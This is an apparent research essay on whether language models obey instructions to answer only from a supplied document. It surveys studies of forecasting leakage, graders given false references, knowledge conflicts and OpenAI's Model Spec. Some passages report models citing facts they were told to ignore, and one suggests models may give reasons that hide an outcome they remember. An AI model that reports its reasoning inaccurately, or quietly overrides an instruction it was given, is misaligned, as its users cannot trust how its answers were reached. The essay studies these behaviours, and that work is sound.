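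The difference in cleanliness is too small to mean much. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so the models learn to justify an outcome they remember. They didn't test that explanation, and part of each gap may arise because the older questions have an easier horizon. Still, DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-5.1 makes it unlikely that a clean trace is a reliable sign of a clean forecast.

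The forecast about Russia and Ukraine shows how little a trace may reveal. Gemini's trace put the historical chance of a ceasefire at around 10% to 20%, but its forecast was 4%. Gemini could have reached the lower figure through honest reasoning or because it knew that the war continued.

Other lapses were visible in what the models wrote. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession. In the trace on Israel and Lebanon, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from 25 November 2024, almost two years after its supposed limit. That question was in the group that no model should have known about. If news close to the outcome had reached some models, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Forbidden facts in a trace are therefore good evidence of a lapse, though their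 absence is only weak evidence that the model obeyed.

### Judging a text about a familiar company

Research in finance comes closer to a source restriction, because the model judges a supplied text. An early test appears in Glasserman and Lin's *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price in the short term, then replaced the company's name and products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again.

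One headline announced that Pfizer would buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 judged the news bad for Allergan, citing debt and the difficulty of merging, but judged it good when Allergan's name was masked. Allergan's shares immediately rose 6%, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have remembered the collapse and given other reasons for its negative judgment, although the test can't prove that.

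A simulated trading strategy earned more when it used the masked headlines, although Glasserman and Lin had expected the real names to help, since GPT-3.5 might have learned in training what the shares did next. Over the period covered by that training, the strategy made an average of 13.84 basis points a day on masked Reuters headlines (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), against 10.74 with the names. A second collection of headlines showed a similar difference, at the edge of statistical significance. Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from what the headline says. The prompt didn't forbid outside knowledge, so GPT-3.5 wasn't disobeying an instruction, but the test shows that a name can change how a model reads an otherwise identical text.

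Masking works less well on longer texts. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of the calls by smaller firms. It named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from a call that mentioned little more than production delays, a retail network and design centers.

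They also asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter and told it to use nothing from after 2010. When the limit appeared only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, GPT-4o correctly said whether growth had passed 2.5% for 98% of the later quarters. Its average error was 0.05 percentage points, far too small for a forecast. When the user's message repeated the limit, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. The wording and position of the instruction therefore made a large difference, although the paper's summary emphasises the failure.

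Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even the refusals don't show that the instruction worked, because the output is the same whether a model is unable to retrieve what it learned or is withholding it. They also prove more generally that no set of answers from a date-limited model can show what the model would have answered if its training had stopped at that date. The 38 refusals may be enough for a user who only wants the model to abstain, but a user who needs answers that don't depend on what the model learned needs other evidence, such as the comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1.

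### Does a date limit resemble a document limit?

Those who think current models obey have a good objection to most of this evidence. A date limit tells the model to ignore some of its knowledge but gives it no text to use instead. The model has to sort what it knows by date, and it may be unable to. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes the failure of such prompts to models' inability to judge reliably when their knowledge became available. A document limit doesn't require this sorting, because the model can look for the answer in the text. In the one-sentence test, none of the five models gave its trained answer. So even if a model can't ignore the pandemic when given a date limit, it may still be able to report what a contract provides.

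The reply is that people also ask for judgments that no document contains. An employer may have a model screen applications using only the CVs, or an analyst may want a forecast based only on a company's report. In these tasks the model has to draw its own conclusion from the evidence in the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider a model fairly safe when it extracts names, dates or reported figures, but not when it assesses sentiment, importance or risk. Their example is a request to list all the risks mentioned in an earnings call from 2007. A model that has read about the financial crisis may pick out the risks that later came true, even though the task looks like simple extraction. Swapping a fact in the document might not reveal this, because such a judgment may not depend on any single fact.

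Grading is a useful middle case because it calls for judgment but has a right answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate's answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false answer, so a candidate who agreed with it should pass and one who gave the true answer should fail.

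Replacing the reference answer reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. The model often marked answers wrong even though they matched the reference it was given. It was evidently falling back on its own knowledge, because accuracy barely fell when the replacement agreed with that knowledge. A more forceful instruction reduced the loss from 49 points to 34, while step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66. A verdict of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model used the supplied text or its own knowledge.

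Newer models did far better. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 3 points on any of the four question sets. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may be more biased as graders, partly because GPT-5.2's performance dropped steeply when documents conflicted with its knowledge, but the direct test of GPT-5 suggests the opposite. However, the false references were short and explicit, so a model could follow them by comparing two answers. When a model marks an essay against a page of criteria, its prior knowledge of the subject has much more room to influence the mark.

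## The view that models should not always obey the restriction

A user who restricts a model to one document usually assumes that the document is good enough. If it is wrong, outdated or missing something important, a model that follows the restriction will give an answer with the same flaw, even when it learned the right answer in training. Some researchers therefore count it as a failure when a model repeats a false claim from the document, while others count the same reply as a success because the user asked what the document states.

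### When the document is wrong

The case for sometimes disobeying the restriction is easiest to see in medicine. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitated psychiatric patients. The medical reference they used gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. They also gave it versions of the reference page with the dose altered. When the page gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When the page gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg, whereas a model that obeyed the restriction would have answered 300 mg.

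This example counts partly against both sides. GPT-4o was right to reject a tenfold overdose, but the answer it gave instead was also wrong. GPT-4o also repeated the more believable error.

*ClashEval* contains 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. For each, the researchers made several false versions of a genuine passage, from subtle to absurd. They multiplied most numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10. Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, "Marisole" (an invented city) or the comical "Miameme". In the prompt, they told the models to use the passage but didn't forbid outside knowledge.

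When GPT-4o answered correctly without a passage and was then given a passage with a false answer, it switched to the false answer 60.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus, from the same period, switched 31.3% of the time. When the model's own answer was wrong and the passage was right, both switched to the passage's answer about 90% of the time. Models followed a passage less often the further it was from the truth and the more confident they had been in their own answer.

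These rates don't show how often false documents mislead models in practice, because the researchers deliberately supplied far more errors than a normal collection contains. The models are also old. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 27 models, also from older families (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3). They added a short claim to multiple-choice questions and attributed it to either a document or the user. When the claim was wrong, the models kept a correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, and they resisted wrong claims less when these came from documents than from users. They accepted correct claims 78% to 90% of the time.

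The newer GPT-5.1 also adopted many false answers in Lai and Huang's test when it was allowed to reject them, so removing the restriction doesn't reliably protect users from bad documents.

*ClashEval* scores models on giving the right answer rather than on obeying the supplied text. Its accuracy figure is in effect the average of two rates: how often a model keeps a right answer when the passage is wrong, and how often it accepts a right passage over its own wrong answer. A model that always gave the passage's answer would score 50%, as would one that ignored every passage. Claude Opus scored highest, at 74.3%.

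### When the user wants the document's answer

A lawyer reviewing a contract may be looking for errors. If a lease requires 300 days' notice where 30 is customary, a model that answers "30 days" hides the clause the client most needs to know about. When an auditor asks whether a company's records support a figure, a model that fills the gap from public reports makes incomplete records look complete. In regulated advice, a bank may have approved every sentence of a product guide, but it has not approved what a model adds from memory, even if the addition is true.

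Sometimes users need to know what a text says, whether or not it is true. A novelist may want answers based on notes in which Napoleon won at Waterloo. A teacher may want to test students on what a set textbook argues. A historian may ask what a medical manual from 1900 recommended, and correcting the manual would spoil the answer.

None of these users would want a model to silently replace the document's answer, and neither would a nurse checking a dose. If the page gives 300 mg and the model answers 30, the nurse gets a safe figure but never learns that the page is dangerous, and the next reader may not use a model. The argument about bad documents is therefore a good reason for a model to point out errors, but a weak one for overriding the text.

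Obedience also has a practical advantage, because models usually answer more accurately from a good document than from memory. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the *ClashEval* questions correctly without a passage and 94.1% with a correct one. On news stories, the figures were 8.8% and 97.1%. A model that relies too readily on its memory could lose that gain.

The rates in *ClashEval* allow a rough estimate of when a model's judgment does better than obedience. Take only the conflicts in which either the document or the model is right, and let r be the share in which it is the document. A perfectly obedient model that never misreads is right in a share r of them. A model that uses its judgment is right in a share

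r × c + (1 − r) × k

where c is how often it accepts a right document and k is how often it keeps its own right answer. This is better than obedience only if

r < k / (1 − c + k)

For Claude Opus, c is 0.901 and k is 0.585, so the threshold is about 86%. For GPT-4o it is about 77%, because k is only 0.327. If the document is right in more than 86% of such conflicts, even Claude Opus would have given more true answers by obeying. A well-maintained company manual is probably right that often, but pages from an open web search may not be. The estimate depends on the kinds of error that the researchers invented. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, though a tenfold overdose matters far more than a wrong Olympic record.

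Making a model more sceptical can also cause errors. In another experiment, Wu, Wu and Zou used GPT-4o's closed-book answer instead of the one it gave with the passage whenever the closed-book answer ranked higher in confidence. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o failed to accept a correct passage about four times as often.

### Letting the user choose

If some users want the document's answer and others want the truth, a model should be able to give either on request. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three instructions. The source restriction, "context only", told the model to use relevant information from the text "even if the knowledge is INCORRECT", and to answer "I don't know" if there was none. "Context first" allowed the model to use its own knowledge when nothing in the text was relevant.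 "Memory first" told it to use its own knowledge if it was certain, and the text otherwise.

They combined each instruction with text that agreed with what the model had learned in training, text that contradicted it, and irrelevant text. The table gives the reply that counts as correct in each case, for a model that learned the true answer in training.

| Instruction | Text agrees | Text contradicts | Text is irrelevant |
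|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | True answer | Text's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context first | True answer | Text's answer | True answer |
| Memory first | True answer | True answer | True answer |

The four models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, a Chinese family of open models, with 7 billion and 72 billion. The questions came from DisentQA, from HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, and from a new dataset, URAQ. Except in the irrelevant condition, each prompt contained one relevant passage at a random position. The number of passages ranged from one to 32 for HotpotQA, 64 for DisentQA and 1,000 for URAQ, whose passages are much shorter.

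To build URAQ, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write simple facts, such as that a hummingbird can hover in mid-air, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o-mini then made a false version of each fact by changing a detail or adding a "not", and wrote a question with a different answer for each version. The researchers kept the questions that took four steps of reasoning. They also tried to keep only facts that all four models had learned, but they checked this with one-step questions. A model could therefore pass the check and still get the four-step question wrong for reasons unrelated to its choice of source.

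The paper's main finding is that no model reached 50% on any dataset, and the smallest Llama scored close to zero. The scores are so low because a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in all nine combinations of instruction and text. A model that was right 92% of the time in each combination would score about 47% overall if its errors were independent.

A model that always follows a contradicting text would be perfect on the first two rows of the table but score zero overall, because it would fail the middle cell of the last row on every question. The headline score is therefore a poor measure of how well the models obeyed the source restriction itself.

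According to the paper's introduction, restricting a model to the text, compared with other instructions, raised accuracy by up to 23 percentage points when the text differed from the model's memory and lowered it by up to 17 points when the text was relevant and correct. The changes were smaller on HotpotQA, which the paper discusses in most detail. When the text contradicted the model's memory, the restriction raised the Qwen models' accuracy by up to nearly 20 points but lowered the Llama models' by up to 10.2. When the text agreed with the model's memory, Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 12.1 points and Llama-3.1-8B up to 4.1.

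When the supplied text contradicts a model's knowledge, "accuracy" means giving the text's false answer under the restriction, but giving the true answer under "memory first". The gain therefore doesn't show that the restriction made answers truer, and part of any gain over "memory first" may come from the change of target. A more careful conclusion is that the Qwen models were more likely to report text that contradicted their knowledge when the prompt ruled out using that knowledge entirely.

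The restriction should have allowed most of the help that the user lost, because the text contained the answer. For each model and dataset, Wu, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 questions that the model got wrong only under the restriction. At least 52% of these errors were "I don't know", and for Qwen2.5-72B it was 95% or more.

Some of the other failures had little to do with sources. One URAQ question asks whether plants make their food by "photosynthesis or moonthesis". Given one irrelevant passage, a model answered "No", perhaps because the prompt required a number, a yes or no, or a name. With 1,000 passages, it did not follow that format and explained photosynthesis correctly.

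The models in this study are now old, and newer ones seem better at switching between sources, at least on easy tasks. GPT-5.5 switched reliably in the one-sentence test, but Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 don't reliably answer from their own knowledge when a user asks them to.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Users rarely say what a model should do if the document turns out to be wrong, so its behavior depends largely on the defaults its developer set. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, and a developer who builds a product on the model outranks the person using it. A company can therefore restrict its help desk to the manual, and a customer can't lift that restriction by asking.

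Other rules in the *Model Spec* favor pointing out errors in the supplied text. By default, the model should not mislead people by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Only an explicit instruction can override this rule, and "Use only the text below" explicitly limits the sources but doesn't forbid mentioning an error. The *Model Spec* also requires the model to consider the intent behind an instruction, and few people who attach a dosage page would want it to hide a dangerous misprint. A brief warning therefore seems more consistent with the *Model Spec* than silence, although a developer could explicitly forbid one.

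Also by default, the model should briefly point out when a conversation may be heading against the user's long-term goals, which are presumed to include finding the truth, and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information". It encourages but doesn't require outside developers to do the same.

OpenAI gives a similar example from programming. A model is asked to add type labels to code that should find the smallest number in a list. The code has a bug that makes it start from zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. If a developer asks for only the modified code, the model should leave the bug alone and not comment on it, since another program may run the output directly. If a person asks in a chat, the model should still leave the bug but mention it after the code. By the same reasoning, a model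 told to use only a document that contains an error would give the document's answer in both settings and add a warning only in the chat.

OpenAI has since revised these norms. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 "clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises". A false document is similar to a false premise because in both cases the user supplies something untrue and asks for a reply that builds on it.

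The norms in the Model Spec describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a "north star". The 2025 version acknowledges that models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests that measure how well its models follow the document.

### Adding a labelled warning

OpenAI's chat example suggests a compromise for documents too. The model would answer from the text, then add a separate note labelled as outside information. For the altered olanzapine page, it would report that the document gives 300 mg, then warn that this is far above the usual maximum and may be dangerous, and that the user should check it.

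The note contains a claim from outside the text, so it breaks a literal reading of the instruction to use only the text. But most people who write that instruction are trying to stop a model from mixing its own knowledge into the answer, and a clearly separate note avoids that. The lawyer with the 300-day notice period would probably welcome the note. The bank might not, since its customers would still receive a sentence that nobody approved. The note could also spoil a study in which readers must judge a document without outside help, or crash software that expects a single number. In these cases, a good solution is to send warnings to a separate field, which the developer can discard or show to staff.

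A more serious objection is that many warnings would be wrong. If the olanzapine page had not been altered, GPT-4o's own wrong answer of 20 mg could have led it to question a correct dose. Without a passage, GPT-4o failed to answer 53% of the questions in *ClashEval* correctly. If it had warned the user every time its own answer differed from the passage, it could have flagged about half of the correct passages. People would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A useful rule would reserve them for cases where the model is confident and a mistake could do real harm.

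Warnings about missing information are harder to get right. A leaflet that leaves out a drug interaction contains no false statement for the model to notice, so the model has to compare the leaflet with everything it knows about the drug. Almost any document omits something relevant, and listing every omission would defeat the purpose of the restriction, but a short note about an omission that could injure someone is easier to defend.

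Whether a reply with a labelled warning counts as obedient depends on the standard used. A matching test that checked only the main answer would pass the olanzapine reply, but a program that searched the whole reply might score it incorrectly because the note contains a second dose. A strict grounding test, such as GRACE's, would fail the reply because nothing on the page supports the claim about the usual maximum, even though the claim is labelled as outside information.

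A fairer test would check the answer against the document and, separately, the warning against the facts. The geography benchmark that labels each claim by source and correctness already has the data needed for such a test. If developers train a model to do well on a test that penalises every outside claim, they will also be training it to leave out the warning about the 300 mg dose.

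## Why the same instruction succeeds in one test and fails in another

In the test with one-sentence documents, all five models, including GPT-5.5, followed false documents when told to use nothing else. In a different test with a very similar instruction, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when a passage conflicted with its beliefs than when it agreed. Older models such as Llama 4 Maverick did as well as GPT-5.5 on the one-sentence documents, so the main reason for the difference can't be that GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.2.

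Jeripity Venkata, who ran the one-sentence test, argues that studies like these disagree because they put models in three different situations. When a model simply receives a document, the document's coherence matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer, how well it learned the fact in training matters most. When the instruction names the source to use, the instruction outweighs everything else. This explains some older disagreements but not the present one, since both tests named the document as the source.

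### One belief, five tasks

The test that GPT-5.2 did badly on comes from *Task Matters*, in which Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models the same conflicts in several kinds of task. They took questions with at least two defensible answers from existing datasets. To find out which answer a model treated as correct, they asked it about each one in several wordings, and kept the question only if the model always accepted one answer and always rejected the other. This left 177 questions for the small model OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

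Requiring models to reject the rival answer guards against their tendency to agree with whatever a user suggests, but it doesn't show that a belief is firm. For example, when asked for the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai, a model could consistently prefer "fishing" as a sensible guess without having learned anything about the place.

Each question came with three main kinds of passage. The agreeing passage supports the model's own answer. The plausible conflict is an existing passage that supports the rival answer, such as one saying that many people in Kodimunai work in IT, medicine and trading. For the implausible conflict, GPT-4o rewrote the material to support a far-fetched answer. In the example in its instructions, the US Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752 instead of the 1890s.

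The models then faced five tasks:

- Copying: return the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
- Passage only: answer from the passage without using external knowledge.
- Own knowledge: ignore the passage and answer from belief.
- Combined: give both the passage's answer and the model's own.
- Two passages: read an agreeing and a conflicting passage, and report both answers.

Outside the copying task, models chose from four options, which included their trained answer.

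Conflict barely affected copying. Sun, Bai and Dredze scored copying by how much the model's words overlapped with an acceptable sentence. None of the five open models lost more than 4 points, and all five scored higher on implausible passages than on agreeing ones. The models did much worse on the passage-only task, which is a source restriction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where "correct" means the answer in the passage.

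| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Every model did worse when the passage conflicted with its own knowledge, though OLMo2-7B got only about three fewer questions right on implausible passages. OLMo2-13B did no better than guessing even when the passage agreed with its knowledge, so we can't infer much about conflict from its results. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on agreeing ones, and calls this the largest gap of any model. That can't be right, because Qwen2.5-14B lost 46 points. The paper uses this claim to argue that larger and better-trained models don't solve the problem, and a 31-point loss in a recent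 commercial model is still serious.

GPT-5.2 did even worse with the reverse instruction, to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. It gave its trained answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. A model that favored its trained knowledge over documents would have done well on this test, so GPT-5.2 seems to have trouble excluding either source when instructed to.

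GPT-5.5 had no such trouble in the one-sentence test, perhaps because the prompt warned of errors and the false sentences were blunt. An existing passage about Kodimunai is much more convincing than those sentences, and a model's conflicting belief may only be a guess.

### Stronger wording and repeated passages

Sun, Bai and Dredze found that more forceful wording did not consistently help, as it should have if the models were misunderstanding the instruction. They tried three versions on Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Averaged over the non-copying tasks, the strongest wording raised Mistral's score from 46% to 49% but cut OLMo's from 45% to 31%.

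The paper concludes that the effect of conflict stays the same whatever the wording, but its detailed figures for Mistral don't support this. On the passage-only task with the middle wording, Mistral scored 45% on agreeing passages and 58% on both kinds of conflict, the reverse of the main result for the same model. The two sets of figures can't come from the same procedure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so this check can't settle whether firmer instructions reduce the effect.

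Changing the passage had clearer effects. Adding an explanation of why the rival answer was right raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 70% to 86%. On the own-knowledge task, where the passage is a distraction, it lowered the model's score from 26% to 4%.

Repeating the conflicting passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation also helped on the passage-only task, and it distracted models less when they had to use their own knowledge. In the two-passage task, repetition changed which answer the models favoured. The share of their errors that gave only the answer they already believed fell from 37% to 15%, while the share that gave only the rival answer rose from 23% to 48%. Someone who supplies five documents copied from one press release may therefore get an answer that gives that release too much weight.

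Repetition adds no information, but it may help a model find something it missed the first time. So if repetition improves a model's answers, that doesn't show the model had already understood the passage and just wasn't using it.

### How misreading can look like disobedience

Sun, Bai and Dredze compare results on passages that agree with a model's knowledge and passages that conflict with it, and take the gap as a sign that models use their own knowledge when told not to. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) warns about this kind of inference because such tests mix a model's ability to understand language with the effects of conflict.

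Let r be the chance that a model reads the passage correctly, and suppose that it always gives the passage's answer when it does. Let m be the chance that, when reading fails, its memory supplies the answer it already believed. With an agreeing passage, memory rescues some of the failures, so accuracy is

r + (1 − r)m

With a conflicting passage, memory supplies the wrong answer, so accuracy is about r. The gap between the two is

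(1 − r)m

Suppose a model reads 70% of passages correctly and remembers the answer to 80% of the rest. It scores 94% when the passages agree with its memory and 70% when they don't, even though it never rejects a passage it read correctly.

A model that misreads the supplied text and then guesses from memory still isn't obeying perfectly, because it should say that it can't find the answer. But it needs a clearer document or better reading skills, while a model that understands the text and disregards it needs to follow instructions better.

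The formula also helps explain the perfect scores in the one-sentence test. Almost any model can read "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", so r is close to 1 and the gap disappears. On the football tables that Wang and Liu altered, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 77% with real facts and 58% with false ones on the hardest questions. A model would get those scores if it misread 42% of the questions and remembered the answers to 45% of the ones it misread.

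Misreading seems unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.2's 31-point loss. Even if its memory made up for 90% of its reading failures, it would have to misread about a third of the passages to lose that much. Two other models had checked that each passage supported its intended answer, and for the five open models they rejected about 2% of the questions or fewer. GPT-5.2 shouldn't so often misread passages that GPT-4o could follow. Qwen2.5-14B would have to misread 58% of the implausible passages to produce its 46-point gap, yet it copied the relevant sentence from them slightly better than from agreeing ones. Picking an option takes more understanding than copying a sentence, but probably not enough to account for that gap. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from models overriding the passage with what they remember, though the published results aren't enough to determine how much.

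Sun, Bai and Dredze repeated the analysis on questions that a model always answered correctly with the agreeing passage. The published scores seem to be running averages across the kinds of passage, since several rows are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which are the running averages of 100, 0, 0 and 0. Undoing the averaging gives an accuracy under plausible conflict of about 43% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Mistral.

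Those are steep falls from 100%, but this selection doesn't rule out misreading, because it also keeps questions where the model misread the passage but answered correctly from memory. In the example with 70% and 80%, the model read the passage correctly in only 74% of the cases it got right. If it misread the passage on the same questions under conflict, its score would fall from 100% to 74% even if memory never overrode what it read.

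Two experiments would separate the explanations. The first would add passages about invented people and places, where memory can neither help nor mislead the model. If models score as badly on these as on passages that conflict with memory, the problem is reading. If they score worse on the conflicting passages, the extra loss is due to the conflict. The second would ask the model to copy the relevant sentence and then answer. A model that copies "IT, medicine and trading" and then chooses "fishing" has found the right text but not used it in its answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze could estimate how often this happens from their existing data, since the same questions appear in the copying and passage-only tasks.

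### Documents about invented people

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the first of these in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept each version consistent, so that casualties still added up to their total and events stayed in order. The questions required the same reasoning in every version, but the models could no longer recognise the subject.

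All nine models did worse on the invented texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on these but only 3.1 on questions whose answers the text stated outright, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. These losses estimate how much memory helps when a text is real, although unfamiliar names may also make a text slightly harder to read. GPT-5.2 lost far more, 31 points, which is another reason to doubt that misreading explains most of that result. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ.

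More reasoning didn't remove the gap. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 3.1 points across all questions at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points at the two higher settings.

Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers on invented texts were the true answers from the original articles. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of failed reasoning questions fit this pattern, depending on the model. They conclude that memory rarely affects reasoning by simply replacing the answer. This finding offers limited reassurance about source restrictions, because a text about an invented space program gives the model little reason to recall Apollo, while a contract that names a real company does prompt the model's memory.

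Texts that mix real and invented details come closer to that situation. As the researchers replaced more of each text, accuracy fell until about half of the details were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Models can't answer from memory when a text is wholly invented, yet they made fewer mistakes on those texts than on half-real ones, so the loss of help from memory can't explain the extra mistakes. The likely cause is that familiar names lead the model to recall facts that the text contradicts. Half-real texts may also be confusing, as passages with swapped names were in earlier tests.

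### Reasoning questions and other languages

The kind of question matters in other languages too. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages, including Swahili, Icelandic and Chinese, on 898 factual questions about people, places and works and 1,000 true-or-false questions that require some reasoning. When a model that could answer correctly on its own was given a false passage in the same language, it kept its answer 13.4% of the time on the factual questions and 28.4% on the reasoning questions.

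Part of that difference may come from the format. On a true-or-false question, any failure to follow the passage counts as keeping the trained answer, but a confused model asked for a name can give a third answer that matches neither. The researchers told models to answer "based on the provided Context" but didn't forbid outside knowledge, and they turned reasoning modes off, so the rates measure how models treat a false passage by default.

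Language made less difference than the kind of question. On factual questions, models kept their trained answer an average of 10.7% of the time in Afrikaans, the lowest rate, and 16.4% in Chinese, the highest. On reasoning questions, the average ranged from 25.1% in Turkish to 30.7% in English. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models keep their own answers to reasoning questions more often in languages with plenty of training text, but the pattern is weak. The rate in Icelandic, which has little training text, was almost as high as in English, and the rate in Japanese was well below both. The choice of model mattered much more than the language. On the English reasoning questions, Aya-Expanse-8B kept its answer 12% of the time and Qwen3-80B 51%.

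The effects were larger when the documents were in different languages. In one experiment, models received a true passage in one language and a false passage in another. On factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65% to 80% of the time when the question was in the language of the true passage, but only 17% to 38% when it was in the language of the false one. (The table's caption labels the conditions differently, but only this reading fits the figures.) The ranges reflect whether Gemini could already answer correctly in each language without the passages. That ability changed accuracy by up to 21 points, while the language of the question changed it by more than 40.

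If a company gives a model a German contract and an English translation that disagrees with it, a German and an English employee could thus get different answers to the same question. This would happen mainly because the model relies on one document over the other for reasons the user never mentioned, rather than because of its memory.

Script also seems to matter for names. When the passage and question were in different languages, passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans corrected mistakes about people and places more often than passages in Chinese, Japanese or Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the shared Latin alphabet. A model that reads a name in Chinese characters has to work out its spelling in the language of the question, so in some of these failures the model may again have misread the passage.

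### Comparing the tests

The table sets out the main differences between the tests of false documents.

| Test | Supplied text | Work required | Form of answer | Outside knowledge forbidden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeripity Venkata | One sentence | Repeat a name | Free | Yes | No trained answers from five models |
| *Task Matters*, passage only | Passage | Paraphrase or infer | Four options | Yes | GPT-5.2 loses about 31 points |
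| Zhao and colleagues, factual | Passage | Find a name | Free | No | Trained answer kept 13.4% of the time |
| Zhao and colleagues, reasoning | Passage | Reason from the passage | True or false | No | Trained answer kept 28.4% of the time |

The main cause is probably the amount of work the task requires. In Sun, Bai and Dredze's experiment, copying held up even when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The passage-only task used the same passages, so text length can't explain the difference between the two tasks. In Wang and Liu's football test, altered facts hurt GPT-5.4-Mini's performance more on harder questions. Each extra step gives the model another chance to misread the text or rely on what it learned in training.

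The multiple-choice format probably adds to the gap. When a model's trained answer is one of the four options, a model that has lost track of the passage can recognise that answer without having to recall it. This raises m, and therefore the score on passages that agree with the trained answer, but not the score on passages that conflict with it. The measured loss then grows even if the model is no less obedient. Nobody has run the passage-only task with and without the options to measure the effect.

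An implausible claim isn't enough by itself to make models disobey the instruction. In the one-sentence test, models accepted absurd statements when told to use only the document. In the passage-only task, implausible passages hurt performance more than plausible ones did in three of the five open models, and less in the other two. Plausibility had a more consistent effect when models were supposed to ignore the passage, because believable passages are harder to ignore.

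### When the user and the document disagree

In a real conversation, the user may also make claims, such as "I think the notice period is 30 days" above a lease that states 300. Li and colleagues tested such cases on their 27 models and estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant increased the relative influence of documents. In the Llama family, users had more influence before this training and documents had more after it.

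This preference for documents helps someone who wants answers from a document, but it's easily disrupted. Models gave more weight to whichever claim came last before the question. Moving the document's claim there raised its typical share of the influence from 22% to 36% on everyday questions and from 20% to 38% on maths problems. The preference also nearly vanished when the claims were worded as natural statements about the question instead of "documents say the answer is 64".

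Li and colleagues then told Qwen3-8B to use only the document's statement and to ignore both the user and its own knowledge. The model relied on the document more and was less likely to keep a correct answer when the document was wrong. Li and colleagues treat this as a drawback of the instruction, but a user who had told the model to use only the document would consider it following the instruction.

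The opposite instruction again worked only in part. When told to rely on its own knowledge and completely ignore any statements from users or documents, Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer against a false claim 57% of the time, up from 45% without the instruction. It abandoned the correct answer in the remaining cases even though each false claim was a single sentence with no evidence behind it.

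## What models do when the supplied text lacks the answer

When the supplied text lacks the answer, a model following the instruction has to abstain, even though nothing in the text competes with the answer in its memory. When the text contains a false answer, the model only has to repeat it, for example by giving "Brazil" from the passage instead of "Ukraine" from memory. Abstaining also takes more checking, because a model can stop reading once it finds an answer but has to go through the whole text to establish that the answer is missing.

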